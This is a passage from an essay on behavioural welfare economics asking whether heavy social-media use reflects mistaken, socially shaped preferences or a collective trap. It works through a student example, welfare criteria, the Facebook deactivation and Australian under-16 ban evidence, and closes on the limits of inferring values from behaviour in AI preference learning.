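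A false belief is also not a changed preference in Bowles's sense. He says he takes aspirin because he dislikes pain and believes the pill in his hand will relieve it. If the pill is really chalk, he is mistaken about the pill, but nothing is wrong with his dislike of pain. Likewise, Ana's false belief doesn't change her desire for her classmates to like her, so she needs better information rather than different tastes.

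### Tastes that adapt to what is available

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the story, and used the phrase to describe how people's preferences can adjust, without their noticing, to what they can get. He contrasted this with people deliberately training themselves to want what they can have.

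Nobody has offered Ana a campus without the app, so she may stop wanting one and decide it would be dull. The psychologist Leon Festinger, whom Bowles quotes, thought people try to keep their opinions consistent with each other and with what they do, which could produce this change. For example, a factory worker who becomes a foreman has to give orders that clash with the opinions he held as a worker, so Festinger expected him to adopt other foremen's opinions fairly quickly. Someone who spends two hours a day on an app she thinks is a waste of time faces a similar clash. She could resolve it by quitting, but if everyone she knows is on the app, it may be easier to think more highly of the app.

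If many TikTok users have adapted in this way, more of them would have wanted a campus-wide shutdown before they joined than the 60% who chose one. Non-users may have adapted in the other direction. A student who gave up TikTok has a motive to think it worthless, which could have inflated the $65 that the average non-user would pay to have it gone. Adaptation could therefore make the trap look smaller among users and larger among non-users, and the experiment did not measure either effect.

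### Tastes people pick up from a group

People learn most of their likes and dislikes from others, and Bowles compares this to picking up an accent. He cites the linguist William Labov, who studied changes in speech in Philadelphia and concluded that people get their basic way of speaking from friends and rivals, not from teachers or radio announcers.

Bowles's model shows how a taste can last even if it makes people worse off. Suppose some students have a taste for constant contact and the rest have a taste for quiet, and new students pick up one or the other. A taste spreads faster if it benefits the people who have it, but also if it is already common. Let *p* be the share of students with a taste for constant contact. The shares stop changing when

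ασ(*p* − *k*)/(1 − α) = benefit of the taste for quiet − benefit of the taste for constant contact

Here α is the weight of conformity relative to benefit, σ is the strength of the pull towards whatever is common, and *k* is the share at which neither taste gains from being common.

For example, let α be 1/2, σ be 4 and *k* be 1/2, and suppose the taste for quiet is always better by 1. The left side is then 4(*p* − 1/2), which equals 1 when *p* is 3/4. If more than three-quarters of students have the taste for constant contact, it spreads to everyone, even though each would be better off with the taste for quiet. If fewer do, it dies out. A month without the app wouldn't change this, because the students would still have the taste.

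The evidence for this kind of conformity is indirect. Ethnic groups keep distinct tastes in food even though parents pass on very little of their own taste to their children, which suggests that people learn from the wider group. In an experiment that Bowles describes, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks and in under four hours changed their attitudes on apparently unrelated subjects, including their values about the individual and society. But changes made that quickly might not last, and Bowles defines preferences as lasting. He concedes that little of the evidence on how institutions shape preferences would convince a confirmed sceptic.

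Bowles writes about markets and other economic institutions, and he explicitly sets aside bandwagon effects, in which people want a product because others have it. To apply his account to an app, we have to assume that daily use shapes people as a job or a market might. He also notes that copying others can be efficient when it is hard to find out for yourself what works, so a taste isn't suspect just because someone picked it up from friends.

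### Actions that change later wants

Dalton and Ghosal (2010), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, study people who overlook how their own actions will change their state of mind. In one example, a student will study only if she feels motivated, and she feels motivated only if she goes jogging first. If she treats her motivation as fixed, she sees no point in jogging, so she skips it, loses her motivation and fails the exam.

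Something similar could happen to Ana on an evening when all her friends are on the app. Staying off keeps her calm, while either a quick look or a long scroll leaves her restless. Her payoffs depend on her state:

| | When calm | When restless |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay off** | 5 | 1 |
| **Quick look** | 6 | 2 |
| **Long scroll** | 4 | 3 |

When Ana is calm, she takes a quick look at the app because that is worth 6 to her and staying off is worth 5. The look makes her restless, so she now prefers a long scroll, which is worth 3. Scrolling keeps her restless, so she gets 3 from then on. If she had stayed off, she would have remained calm and kept getting 5, even with all her friends still on the app.

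In each state, Ana picks the option that is best for her in that state, but she mistakenly treats the state as fixed. Dalton and Ghosal call this kind of choice a behavioural decision, and one that takes the feedback into account a standard decision. If an economist asks Ana on a restless evening what she would need to stay off, she will say 2, the difference between 3 and 1. But she would be better off by 2 once she had calmed down, so her true individual surplus is −2.

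This is the strongest case for the mistaken-preference view, because Ana would gain by quitting alone but her choices suggest she wouldn't. Dalton and Ghosal's model has only one person, but other people affect the value of the quick look, which is worth 6 because Ana's friends are posting. If it were worth only 4, a calm Ana would stay off and remain calm.

Ana's problem isn't a lack of self-control, because she never does anything that she thinks at the time is worse for her. It also isn't temptation as Gul and Pesendorfer model it. In their model, she would pay in advance to have the app removed, but here she would refuse to lock her phone even when calm, because she expects to gain 1 from a quick look.

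Dalton and Ghosal show that choices can reveal this kind of error. Suppose a new setting rules out quick looks, so Ana can only stay off or scroll for a long time. She now stays off if she is calm, because 5 is better than 4, but still scrolls if she is restless. Removing the quick look, which she never settled on, has made staying off a lasting outcome. Someone who foresaw the feedback would make the same choice whether or not an option she had rejected was available, so comparing choices with and without that option can be used to test for the error. Dalton and Ghosal develop the theory but don't apply it to social media data.

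### Posting what is popular

People can also seem to change their views when they have only changed what they post. Kanik and Hakobyan (2024), in *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media*, model users whose opinions never change. These users enjoy getting likes and seeing popular posts that match their opinion, and dislike seeing popular posts that don't, especially when the posts are far from their own view.

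Suppose 100 students are arguing about an election, with 45 on each side and 10 in the middle. Everyone sees every post and likes only the ones they agree with. A neutral post gets 9 likes, and a partisan one from the same student gets 45. If all 10 neutral students post partisan views to get more likes, no neutral posts remain, and these students disagree with everything they read. They may all be worse off than if they had all posted honestly, but each still does better by posting what is popular.

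Kanik and Hakobyan call this a popularity trap and find that it arises on intense topics. When most of society agrees, as during a national celebration, people with strong opinions fall into the trap and post neutral content instead. On light topics, social media leaves everyone in the model better off. Feeds that show people more of what they already prefer make the trap less common, because a neutral student with a mostly neutral audience has less to gain by taking a side.

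An observer who reads the posts would think that 10 neutral students had become partisans, though nobody's opinion has changed. The difference between their posts and their opinions should show up if the platform hides the likes or a researcher asks the students in private. In a model of conformity, people want to be like others and gain when others join them. Each neutral student instead wants the other nine to keep posting neutral content while she collects likes.

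So popularity traps are not evidence that social media changes what people want. They could still lead to false beliefs, because a student who takes the posts at face value will think the campus is more divided than it is. Kanik and Hakobyan leave this possibility out of their model to isolate the effect of likes.

### Can economists explain away every change of taste?

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argue that economists can explain behaviour without assuming that tastes change. They assume that tastes are fixed and much the same everywhere. On their account, people want things they make for themselves out of goods, time and skill, rather than the goods they buy. When behaviour changes, Stigler and Becker look for a change in the cost of making those things.

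Someone who hears a lot of good music usually comes to want more of it. Stigler and Becker say that she always wanted what they call music appreciation, and that listening has made her better at producing it. They call this accumulated skill consumption capital. An hour of music now gives her more appreciation than it used to, so she spends more of her effort on it. Heroin has the opposite effect, because past use lowers the euphoria a person gets from each dose. He may take more and more while enjoying it less, even though his taste for euphoria hasn't changed.

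Stigler and Becker's treatment of fashion comes closest to a collective trap. A person's social distinction is the sum of what her surroundings give her and what she adds herself. When other people take up a new fashion, they gain distinction partly by reducing hers, so she has to add more to make up for the loss. Stigler and Becker write that people are often "forced" to conform. Suppose Ana's distinction is 8 when nobody uses the app, falls to 3 when Ben joins, and would rise to 7 if she joined too. She joins and is still 1 worse off than at the start, though her taste for distinction hasn't changed. This is the kind of trap the failed-aggregation view describes.

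Stigler and Becker can also explain why young people take to new things faster than their parents without assuming that the young are more impressionable. Older people have built up skills that suit the old ways and have fewer years left to benefit from new ones.

But this method can explain almost any change in behaviour. When someone's behaviour changes, an economist can look for something else that changed at the same time and add it to that person's utility function. If he finds nothing, he can suppose that something unobserved changed. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis can't be directly proved, and they defend it by the useful predictions it yields. Those predictions are a good reason for economists to look for changed prices before they appeal to changed tastes, but they don't show that tastes never change.

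A fixed preference doesn't guarantee a good choice either. Stigler and Becker explain advertising as a source of knowledge, "whether real or fancied", about what a product will do for the buyer. A misled buyer has the same tastes as before, but she may buy the wrong thing. They also argue that a heroin user is better off than if somebody stopped him, but only if he accurately foresaw the harm. Dalton and Ghosal's Ana doesn't meet this condition. Her payoffs can be written as a single fixed ranking of actions paired with states of mind, as Stigler and Becker would want, yet she gets a payoff of 3 when she could have had 5.

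Stigler and Becker's objection is therefore strong against the claim that tastes themselves have changed, but much weaker against the claim that people in a trap choose badly. The tests that follow can't distinguish a new taste from new consumption capital if economists may define that capital however they like. But they can show whether a person's valuations depend on what she has been living with, and whether she expected them to change.

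### Valuing a product before and after a break

To test whether living among users changes preferences, researchers would ideally ask students to price each social state before they arrive on campus and again a year later. If only their circumstances had changed, students would value each state the same both times. Some students would also need to spend the year among people who rarely use the app, since everyone changes a bit in their first year at university.

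It is easier to run this in reverse, by taking a product away from people who already use it. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomized experiment in which some Facebook users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2018. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They reported greater well-being and became less politically polarized, but they also knew less about the news. Afterwards they valued Facebook less than they otherwise would have and used it much less, even though they were free to return.

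The experiment took participants off Facebook while their friends stayed on, so it didn't measure what a world without Facebook would be worth to them. But this makes it a good test of whether people overstate what they would lose by quitting alone, a question the TikTok and Instagram experiments left open. Facebook users in 2018 seem to have done so to some extent. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate what users gain. The lower valuations may still have been positive, though.

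The valuations may have fallen because the participants had expected a miserable month and found it bearable, which corrected a false belief. They may also have lost a habit, as Ana does when she calms down. Stigler and Becker could say that four weeks away had run down the participants' Facebook capital, or that the participants had found better ways to spend the time and so needed the site less. Or perhaps the participants had talked themselves into thinking that they hadn't missed much. On every account except the last, their earlier use overstated what Facebook would be worth to them after a month away, but only some of these accounts involve a change of taste.

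The drop in use lasted, so the people who stayed away have probably learned something about how the site affects them or come to want it less. In the example with the quick look, Ana would instead go back to her old use as soon as the month ended, because she would again see a look as harmless.

### Correcting false beliefs

If a false belief keeps someone on an app, correcting it should weaken their wish to stay. Researchers have tested such corrections in many experiments on other topics. Corrections generally change people's beliefs about others, as Bursztyn and Yang report, but they change behaviour only sometimes, and often only right after people receive them.

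If correcting a belief has only a weak effect on behaviour, the belief may never have been the main reason for the behaviour, or the behaviour may have become a habit that no longer depends on the belief. In a collective trap, Ana may also believe the correction completely and sensibly carry on as before, since she would still lose if she left on her own.

A good experiment would therefore measure valuations as well as use. Researchers could tell a random half of the students how their classmates actually regard people who aren't on the app, then ask every student how much money she would need to quit alone and how much she would pay for a shutdown. If students had been overestimating how badly others would treat them, those who heard the truth should ask for less to quit alone, but their answers about a shutdown should hardly change.

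### After a joint removal

The most direct test would be to remove an app from a whole community, wait, and ask whether people want it back. If preferences are fixed, people who wanted the app gone should still be glad, and those who liked it should still want it. If living with the app had distorted what people wanted, some of its former supporters should now prefer life without it. But people may also play down anything they have lost, which could produce the same result. Researchers could check for that by bringing the app back for a while and asking again.

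Australia has come closest to trying this. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first official evaluation, by the online safety regulator eSafety, covers 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered questions just before the ban and about three months into it.

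| | Before the ban | Three months in |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Child agrees that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Child agrees that kids without social media are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

The first two rows show that the ban did not remove the network. About half of the children who still had accounts said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. Children can also use many of these platforms without an account or through someone else's account. Few of them have therefore experienced life without social media, so the evaluation can't show how they feel about it.

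It does show beliefs about others changing faster than use. If "use" includes watching any YouTube video, most children used social media throughout, but some stopped believing that most did. If it means having an account, a slight majority of children used social media at first but not later, and about three-quarters still believed that most did. These overall figures may hide large differences between 10-year-olds and 15-year-olds, who would each have been thinking of children their own age.

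The fall in the belief that other children are missing out is the closest the evaluation comes to measuring a change in what children lose by staying off. The belief could have fallen without any change in preferences, because fewer children had accounts and there was less to miss. Some children may also have found that they had exaggerated what they would miss, and others may have played down the loss of their own accounts, as in sour grapes. eSafety plans to compare children who kept their accounts with those who lost them. If sour grapes explains the fall, the belief should have fallen mainly among those who lost their accounts.

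The regulator hasn't yet asked the children whether they support the ban, but it plans to in later rounds. According to AAP's *More young people like social media ban than oppose it*, the education technology company Year13 surveyed more than 1,000 Australians aged 12 to 24 and found that more supported the ban than opposed it. However, more than half of those directly affected opposed it. Older respondents could support the ban without giving anything up, so their answers don't show that people stop wanting social media once it is gone.

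Many children may want to keep social media but change it. In surveys that Ipsos ran for the Family Online Safety Institute, 75% of children thought social media companies should create accounts with extra protections for teenagers. A child who wants a safer version of an app could oppose the ban and still be unhappy with the app as it is.

Parents' answers in the official evaluation give a clearer comparison, because eSafety asked them about both the pressure they felt and the ban itself. The share who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allow fell from 22.6% to 17.3%, and the share who thought it common for their child's peers to have accounts fell from 73.4% to 60.0%. But support for the ban barely changed, from 68.6% before it began to 68.1% three months in. We would expect this if parents' preferences had stayed the same while saying no to their children became easier.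 The evidence is modest, because eSafety compared the same families before and after without a comparison group, and three months may be too short for preferences to change.

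## When a preference shaped by others counts as a mistake

Even if an experiment proved that living among users changes what people want, it wouldn't show that the new wants are mistaken. Suppose Ana moves to a town where everybody speaks Welsh, and she soon wants to speak it too. She wants this only because her neighbours speak it, but her wish is sound, because Welsh is how she will make friends and find work there. Her wish would still be sound if everyone in the town, Ana included, would rather they all spoke Spanish.

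She may also come to love the sound of Welsh, a taste she has picked up from her neighbours and not just a response to what is useful. But people pick up most of their tastes from others, including the taste for quiet that might lead a student to delete an app. A rule that discounted every preference with a social origin would discount the student's wish to delete the app as well as her friends' wish to keep it.

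So anyone who calls a preference mistaken has to point to some defect besides its origin. Economists and philosophers disagree about which defects count, and some think a preference can be free of mistakes and still deserve no weight.

### Inferring goals and errors together

Gul and Pesendorfer define what is better for a person by what she would choose. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, think that people often fail to choose what serves their goals, but that economists can still infer those goals from behaviour. Their method has three steps:

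1. Make weak assumptions about what a person wants, such as that she prefers more money to less, so that her bets reveal her beliefs.
2. Compare those beliefs with the facts.
3. If they differ, look for a theory of her error that also explains her behaviour elsewhere, and use it to work out her goals.

Suppose a fair coin has just come up heads six times, and a woman can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads gives her a 55% chance of winning a dollar, while a correct bet on tails gives her only a 45% chance. She bets on tails. She may enjoy losing money, but more likely she believes that tails is "due", an error known as the gambler's fallacy. Now suppose that after the same six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. We can infer that she prefers blueberries only because we know she mistakenly thinks tails is more likely.

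The same method could separate what Ana wants from what she believes. Suppose quitting alone would be worth −1 to her if her friends kept inviting her out. She acts as though it would be worth −5, either because she thinks her friends would probably drop her or because even a small chance of that terrifies her. Her bets on how other students fared after quitting could show which. If she bets as though the chance of being dropped is one half, being dropped must be worth −9 to her. If friends actually drop only one quitter in twenty, quitting would be worth −1.4 to her on average, which is better than the −2 she gets from using the app. Using it is then a mistake by her own standards, because this calculation corrects her estimate of the risk but keeps the value she places on her friends.

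Ana has to bet on other students because the method can fail when a person already has a stake in the event. She might value money differently if her own friends had dropped her.

A harder problem is that behaviour can reveal a mistake without revealing which choice was mistaken. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who expects and wants to give birth without an anaesthetic, but asks for one during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to her welfare if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she lacked the self-control to carry out her plan. The same problem arises when a student plans a month off an app and returns on the third day. She may have underestimated how lonely she would be, or she may have been right to want the month off but lacked the self-control to finish it.

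### Deferring to choice unless there is reason to distrust it

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to say what is good for a person without a theory of her goals. They describe each situation in which she chooses by a pair (S, d). S is the set of options. The "ancillary condition" d is anything else about the situation that may affect her choice but isn't part of what she gets, such as the order in which a menu lists the dishes. C(S, d) is the set of options she is willing to choose in that situation, and G is the collection of situations in which the economist trusts her choices. Their criterion is:

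a P\* b if and only if b ∉ C(S, d) for every (S, d) in G where S contains both a and b

a is unambiguously better for a person than b if she never chooses b when a is available. If she sometimes chooses each over the other, the criterion doesn't rank them. For example, a shopper takes strawberry jam when the shop has only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when it has thirty flavours. Her choices don't settle whether taking the jam or leaving with nothing is better for her.

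Bernheim and Rangel prove that this criterion never produces a cycle, such as ranking a above b, b above c and c above a. They also prove that it ranks as many options as any criterion can without overruling some choice in G.

The economist can make the criterion more decisive by removing situations from G, but she needs evidence that the person misunderstood the options in those situations. Suppose a man chooses one thing when he hears the full description of his options and another when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should trust the choice he made after hearing everything. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in situations that aren't suspect.

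In 2016, Bernheim kept this criterion but gave it a different justification. He doubts that people have "true preferences" in their heads. Someone who is worried about money, pleased about work and itching from a mosquito bite may have no overall sense of how well she is doing until a choice or a question makes her weigh these things. She may weigh them differently on different occasions. Suppose that on some days Ana asks for 3 to quit alone, and on others she asks for 6. If the economist has no reason to distrust either answer, he can conclude only that using the app is worth between 3 and 6 to her while Ben uses it.

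Bernheim defers to people's judgments about what they care about for its own sake, and to their judgments about the means to it as long as they understand what those means lead to. In his example, a woman chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She picks the yellow one because she misremembers it as holding bananas. This is a mistake if she would have picked the red box after looking inside both. But if she likes pears more than apples, she was right to pick the yellow box even though she was wrong about what it held. Similarly, Ana could overestimate how bad quitting the app would be and still be right to use it.

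Bernheim's approach makes the mistaken-preference view harder to defend. He imagines an economist who claims that a man who never orders salad really prefers it, but habit stops him from ordering it. If no setting would lead the man to order salad, Bernheim does not accept that, by the man's own judgment, salad would make him better off. Likewise, a critic who says that living among an app's users has distorted what Ana wants should be able to name a setting without the distortion, such as a month away from the app, and predict that she would choose differently there.

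### Two answers about two different states

Ana uses the app when Ben does, and she would also pay to have it shut down. These choices don't conflict by Bernheim and Rangel's criterion.

| Options open to Ana | She chooses | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both use, only Ben uses | Both use | "Both use" P\* "only Ben uses" |
| Only Ana uses, nobody uses | Nobody uses | "Nobody uses" P\* "only Ana uses" |
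| Both use, nobody uses | Nobody uses | "Nobody uses" P\* "both use" |

She never chooses one state over another in one row and then reverses that choice in a different row. Her two choices therefore aren't evidence that she is confused, or that one of them fails to express what she wants.

The table treats Ben's use of the app as part of each of Ana's options, not as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest distinguishing the two by asking whether a feature of the situation would change if a planner made the choice instead of the person. Ben would be on the app whether Ana or a planner chose, so his use is part of what she gets.

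Bernheim and Rangel assume that the economist knows or can predict what a person would choose from every finite set of options, including the set in the last row, which Ana never faces in daily life.

The criterion is less decisive about a student who votes to ban an app before she arrives on campus but votes to keep it two years later. Suppose both votes are about whether the campus should have the app in her third year. The date of each vote is then an ancillary condition, because it is a fact about the circumstances of her choice rather than about what she will get. Her votes conflict, so neither outcome is unambiguously better for her.

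When a person's choices are consistent within each month and she faces the same sets of options in both, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion treats Ana in September and Ana in June like two people. A change is a clear improvement only if it is better for both. In September, Ana ranks "nobody uses" above "both use". If a year among users has made her dread exclusion, she still ranks them that way in June, so closing the app is unambiguously better for her. If she has instead grown attached to the app, her June ranking is the reverse, and the criterion gives no answer.

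Bernheim and Rangel think Ana can't settle the matter by saying which vote should count. If an economist asks her in June whether to follow her September vote or her June vote, her answer is one more choice made in June. Asking her in September has the same flaw.

An economist could instead look for evidence that one of the votes rests on a misunderstanding. Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* describes an experiment in which heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who were satiated when they answered offered significantly less than those who were craving, though all were long-time addicts choosing for the same future situation. People seem to misjudge wants they don't currently feel. A newcomer may therefore underestimate how much she will enjoy the app once she is attached to it. But a student who is already attached may overestimate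 how much she would miss it after a year without it, so this evidence could discredit either vote.

### Preferences that are real but shouldn't count

Envy needn't involve a mistake. A man who envies his neighbour's watch may know exactly how he feels and correctly predict that he would feel better if nobody could buy such a watch.

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), would disregard his envy anyway. Harsanyi wants society to promote what people would prefer if they had the relevant facts, thought carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. But he excludes antisocial preferences such as envy, malice and sadism, even if people would still hold them under those conditions. He argues that we care about satisfying other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person doesn't oblige us to help him hurt another.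 The philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), also defends filtering out some preferences before they enter a social decision, instead of only restricting what the decision may do.

Such a filter can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a luxury brand is worth 20 to each of the 40 people in a town who own it and makes each of the other 60 people worse off by 15.

| What counts | Owners | Non-owners | Total |
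|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40 × 20 = 800 | 60 × (−15) = −900 | −100 |
| Everything except envy | 40 × 20 = 800 | 60 × (−5) = −300 | +500 |
| Everything except envy and the pleasure of outranking others | 40 × 5 = 200 | 60 × (−5) = −300 | −100 |

Nobody's tastes or beliefs differ between the rows. The second row leaves out envy, assuming that it makes up 10 of each non-owner's loss of 15 and that the other 5 is a practical disadvantage, such as worse treatment by shopkeepers. The brand then looks good for the town. But if envy doesn't count because it is ill will, the owners' pleasure in having what others lack seems open to the same objection. If that pleasure makes up 15 of each owner's gain of 20, excluding it too makes the brand look bad again.

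The filter is also hard to apply, because choices may not reveal envy. Kőszegi and Rabin describe someone who dislikes doing worse than the people around her but never acts on it, because hurting them would make her feel even worse. Her choices could look the same as those of someone who is glad for her neighbours. The luxury-brand survey is similarly ambiguous, since a person who would rather the brands didn't exist may envy people who own their products or may resent real disadvantages.

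Bernheim grants that one can argue against deferring to sadistic preferences. But he thinks anyone who wants to replace informed choice with another ideal has to confront thousands of years of philosophical controversy and produce a specific proposal.

### Is there a rational person inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the idea that economists can find a person's real preferences by correcting her choices. They argue that much of behavioural economics treats a human being as a rational agent that knows what it wants, inside a psychological shell that garbles its instructions. But nobody has explained how the agent came to have complete and consistent preferences.

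One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at about $3. Students who were first given the mug and could then sell it wanted about $7, though both groups faced the same possible outcomes. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $3 is too low or $7 is too high. The $55 that the average TikTok user wanted in return for quitting while others stayed may raise the same difficulty, because she was also giving up something she already had.

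Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent on the counter. Suppose he acquires Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He now knows everything about how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he may still find nothing that settles how much enjoyment to give up for a bit of health. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by still taking whichever is more prominent.

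A perfect reasoner in Ana's place would know which parties she would miss by quitting. But she might still think they matter little on a quiet morning and a great deal on a Friday night. So correcting all of Ana's errors of fact and logic wouldn't necessarily leave a single answer about how much the parties matter.

A person whom others had never influenced would have no language and few recognisable tastes, so her preferences, if she had any, would hardly be Ana's. This is a serious objection to anyone who claims to know what Ana would want without that influence.

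The objection is much weaker against correcting a belief about the world. Infante and colleagues accept that consumers make a mistake when they pay more than they need to for identical electricity, because prices are a matter of fact. Whether Ana's friends would stop inviting her is also a matter of fact, so she can be wrong about it even if she has no inner agent.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion also doesn't assume that a complete ranking exists. Infante and colleagues say it is similar to the approach they criticise, but they recognise that it ranks two options only when a person's trusted choices between them agree. They find it "rather unhelpful" before the economist removes suspect choices. That is a fair complaint about how often the criterion gives an answer, but it is different from the complaint that the criterion invents a rational agent. Bernheim's later account explicitly calls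 true preferences a fiction.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had made Hausman's defence of correcting preferences one of their main targets. In his reply, *On the Econ within* (2016), Hausman questions their claims that corrected preferences have no basis in psychology, that there is little evidence about them, and that policy should help people choose instead of satisfying them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that his reply still implicitly relies on an inner rational agent. According to *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2022), economists still have no explicit consensus on what these corrected, or "purified", preferences are supposed to be.

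### When choosing brings guilt or pride

Even a well-informed choice can be a poor guide to what is good for someone if the act of choosing affects how she feels. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky study this problem in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, the paper that discusses Norma and her friend.

Their proof resembles the one that added k(X) to both of Ana's payoffs. If we add to a person's utility any amount that depends only on which options she had, her choices stay the same, but having those options can become very pleasant or very painful.

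Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky therefore study both people's choices and their reported feelings. In an online experiment, participants divided small sums with a partner. For example, a participant could take $2 and leave the partner 50 cents, or take $4 and leave nothing. In other rounds, a computer chose the division. Participants rated seven reactions, including guilt, pride and satisfaction with the money, on a five-point scale. The researchers used participants' choices to estimate how much each reaction mattered to them, then compared the value of the same division when the participant chose it and when the computer did.

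Participants benefited more from a given division when the computer chose it without revealing the alternative. The difference was larger for unequal divisions, which people may feel guilty about choosing themselves. An economist who relied only on their choices would therefore overstate how much they gained from a more equal division. She might even conclude that they wanted to be assigned the more equal division when they would have preferred to be assigned the unequal one.

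A vote to remove an app could be a choice of this kind. Suppose the app is a trap, and closing it is worth 2 to Ana. If she would feel guilt worth −3 for taking it away from Ben, she will vote to keep it, and an economist will wrongly conclude that the app benefits her. Suppose instead that the app works like a telephone, and closing it is worth −3 to her. If she would feel pride worth 4 at standing up to a technology company, she will vote to close it, and the economist will wrongly conclude that the app harms her.

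The way people vote probably affects which error is more likely. A student deciding for a whole campus, as in the TikTok experiment, could feel responsible for the result. In a secret ballot of thousands, one vote hardly ever decides the result, so a student should feel little guilt about it, but she could still feel proud of voting for what she thinks is right. On a campus where people admire those who reject social media, a ballot might therefore overstate how many would be better off without it.

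People may also care about who makes the decision. Respondents in surveys by Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky expected to benefit more from measures to improve their own behaviour if taking part was voluntary. A student might therefore welcome a pact to quit an app but resent a ban on it, even if everyone would leave the app either way.

Researchers could adapt the experiment by asking students how they would feel if they closed the app themselves, if the university closed it and if it stayed open. They could then weight each feeling by how much it matters in the students' other choices. But the method works only if the questions cover every feeling that matters, including loneliness and boredom. Students would also have to predict feelings that develop over weeks, which is harder than predicting how they will feel about a few dollars.

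### Five cases

In the envy case below, Ana would pay to have a luxury brand banned. In the other cases, she uses the app while her classmates do. Bernheim's approach and Bernheim and Rangel's are in the same column because they lead to the same verdicts, though for different reasons.

| Case | Kőszegi and Rabin | Bernheim and Rangel, and Bernheim | Harsanyi and Goodin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users really are excluded | No mistake | Defer to her choice | Her preference counts |
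| She only imagines the exclusion | A mistake if the truth would change her choice | Set her choice aside if she misread information she had and would otherwise quit | Harsanyi counts what she would want if she knew the truth |
| She envies owners of luxury goods | No mistake if she predicts her feelings correctly | Defer to her choice | Her envy is real but doesn't count |
| Years of use have given her a taste for the app | A mistake only if she misjudged how her wants would change or what the app does for her | No ranking if her earlier and later choices conflict and neither is suspect | Her preference counts, but they don't settle whether the old or the new one does |
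| She enjoys doing what others do | No mistake | Defer to her choice | Her preference counts |

Her use of the app is not a mistake by any of these standards when the exclusion is real. If the app is still a trap, the failed-aggregation view describes it correctly.

Conformity that Ana enjoys also isn't a mistake by these standards. Infante and colleagues quote Hausman's list of flaws that distort preferences, which includes conformity alongside overconfidence and addiction. But people conform for different reasons. If Ana joins the app because she assumes that so many people can't be wrong about it, she may be mistaken, and evidence about the app could change her mind. If she just likes being part of what everyone is doing, she has no belief to correct. People who enjoy conforming can still end up in a trap, because they might enjoy staying off the app together even more.

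Imagined exclusion is the clearest case for the mistaken-preference view, and data can help to settle it. The standards disagree only if Ana had no way of finding out the truth. Suppose her classmates all pretend to care who is on the app but don't. Kőszegi and Rabin would still call her use a mistake, because they compare her belief with the facts. Bernheim would not, because his definition requires that she misread information available to her, and she read it correctly. He could still recommend telling her the truth and deferring to what she chooses next.

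Better data would narrow the disagreement about envy and acquired tastes but not end it. An experiment might show how much of the harm from a luxury brand is envy and how much is practical disadvantage, but not whether envy should count. An economist who counts envy in full is making a moral judgment, just as Harsanyi does by leaving it out.

With acquired tastes, researchers might find that the student misjudged the app when she voted to ban it, or when she voted to keep it. But suppose she understood the app both times and had come to want something different. Someone would then have to decide whether to act on her earlier preferences or her current ones. They couldn't decide this from her choices, because each choice reflects only what she wanted when she made it.

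## What each view implies for learning values from behaviour

An economist who can't tell which of Ana's choices reflects what is good for her can just report them all. An AI system that acts for her needs some estimate of what she wants in order to decide what to do. Engineers usually get that estimate from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a program observes what a person does and looks for a reward function, a score for each outcome, that would explain it. Many recommender systems, which choose the posts in a feed, rest on the assumption that the post a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding.

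### What the standard model can learn

People don't always pick their best option, so the learner needs a model with some noise in it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common one, called Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

The chance that a person makes choice c rises with the utility she expects from it, E[U(c)]. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

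Let β be 1. When Ben uses the app, using it is worth −2 to Ana and staying off is worth −5, so:

P(Ana uses) = e^−2 / (e^−2 + e^−5) = 1 / (1 + e^−3) ≈ 0.95

If the app works like a telephone, the two payoffs are +3 and 0. The difference is still 3, so the probability is still 0.95. When Ben is off the app, the probability is 0.27 in both cases.

After a thousand evenings, the learner has a good estimate of both differences but no evidence about which app it is watching. If it started by giving each app a 50% chance, it still does. More data of the same kind can't help, for the same reason that an economist couldn't detect a difference in welfare from identical choices.

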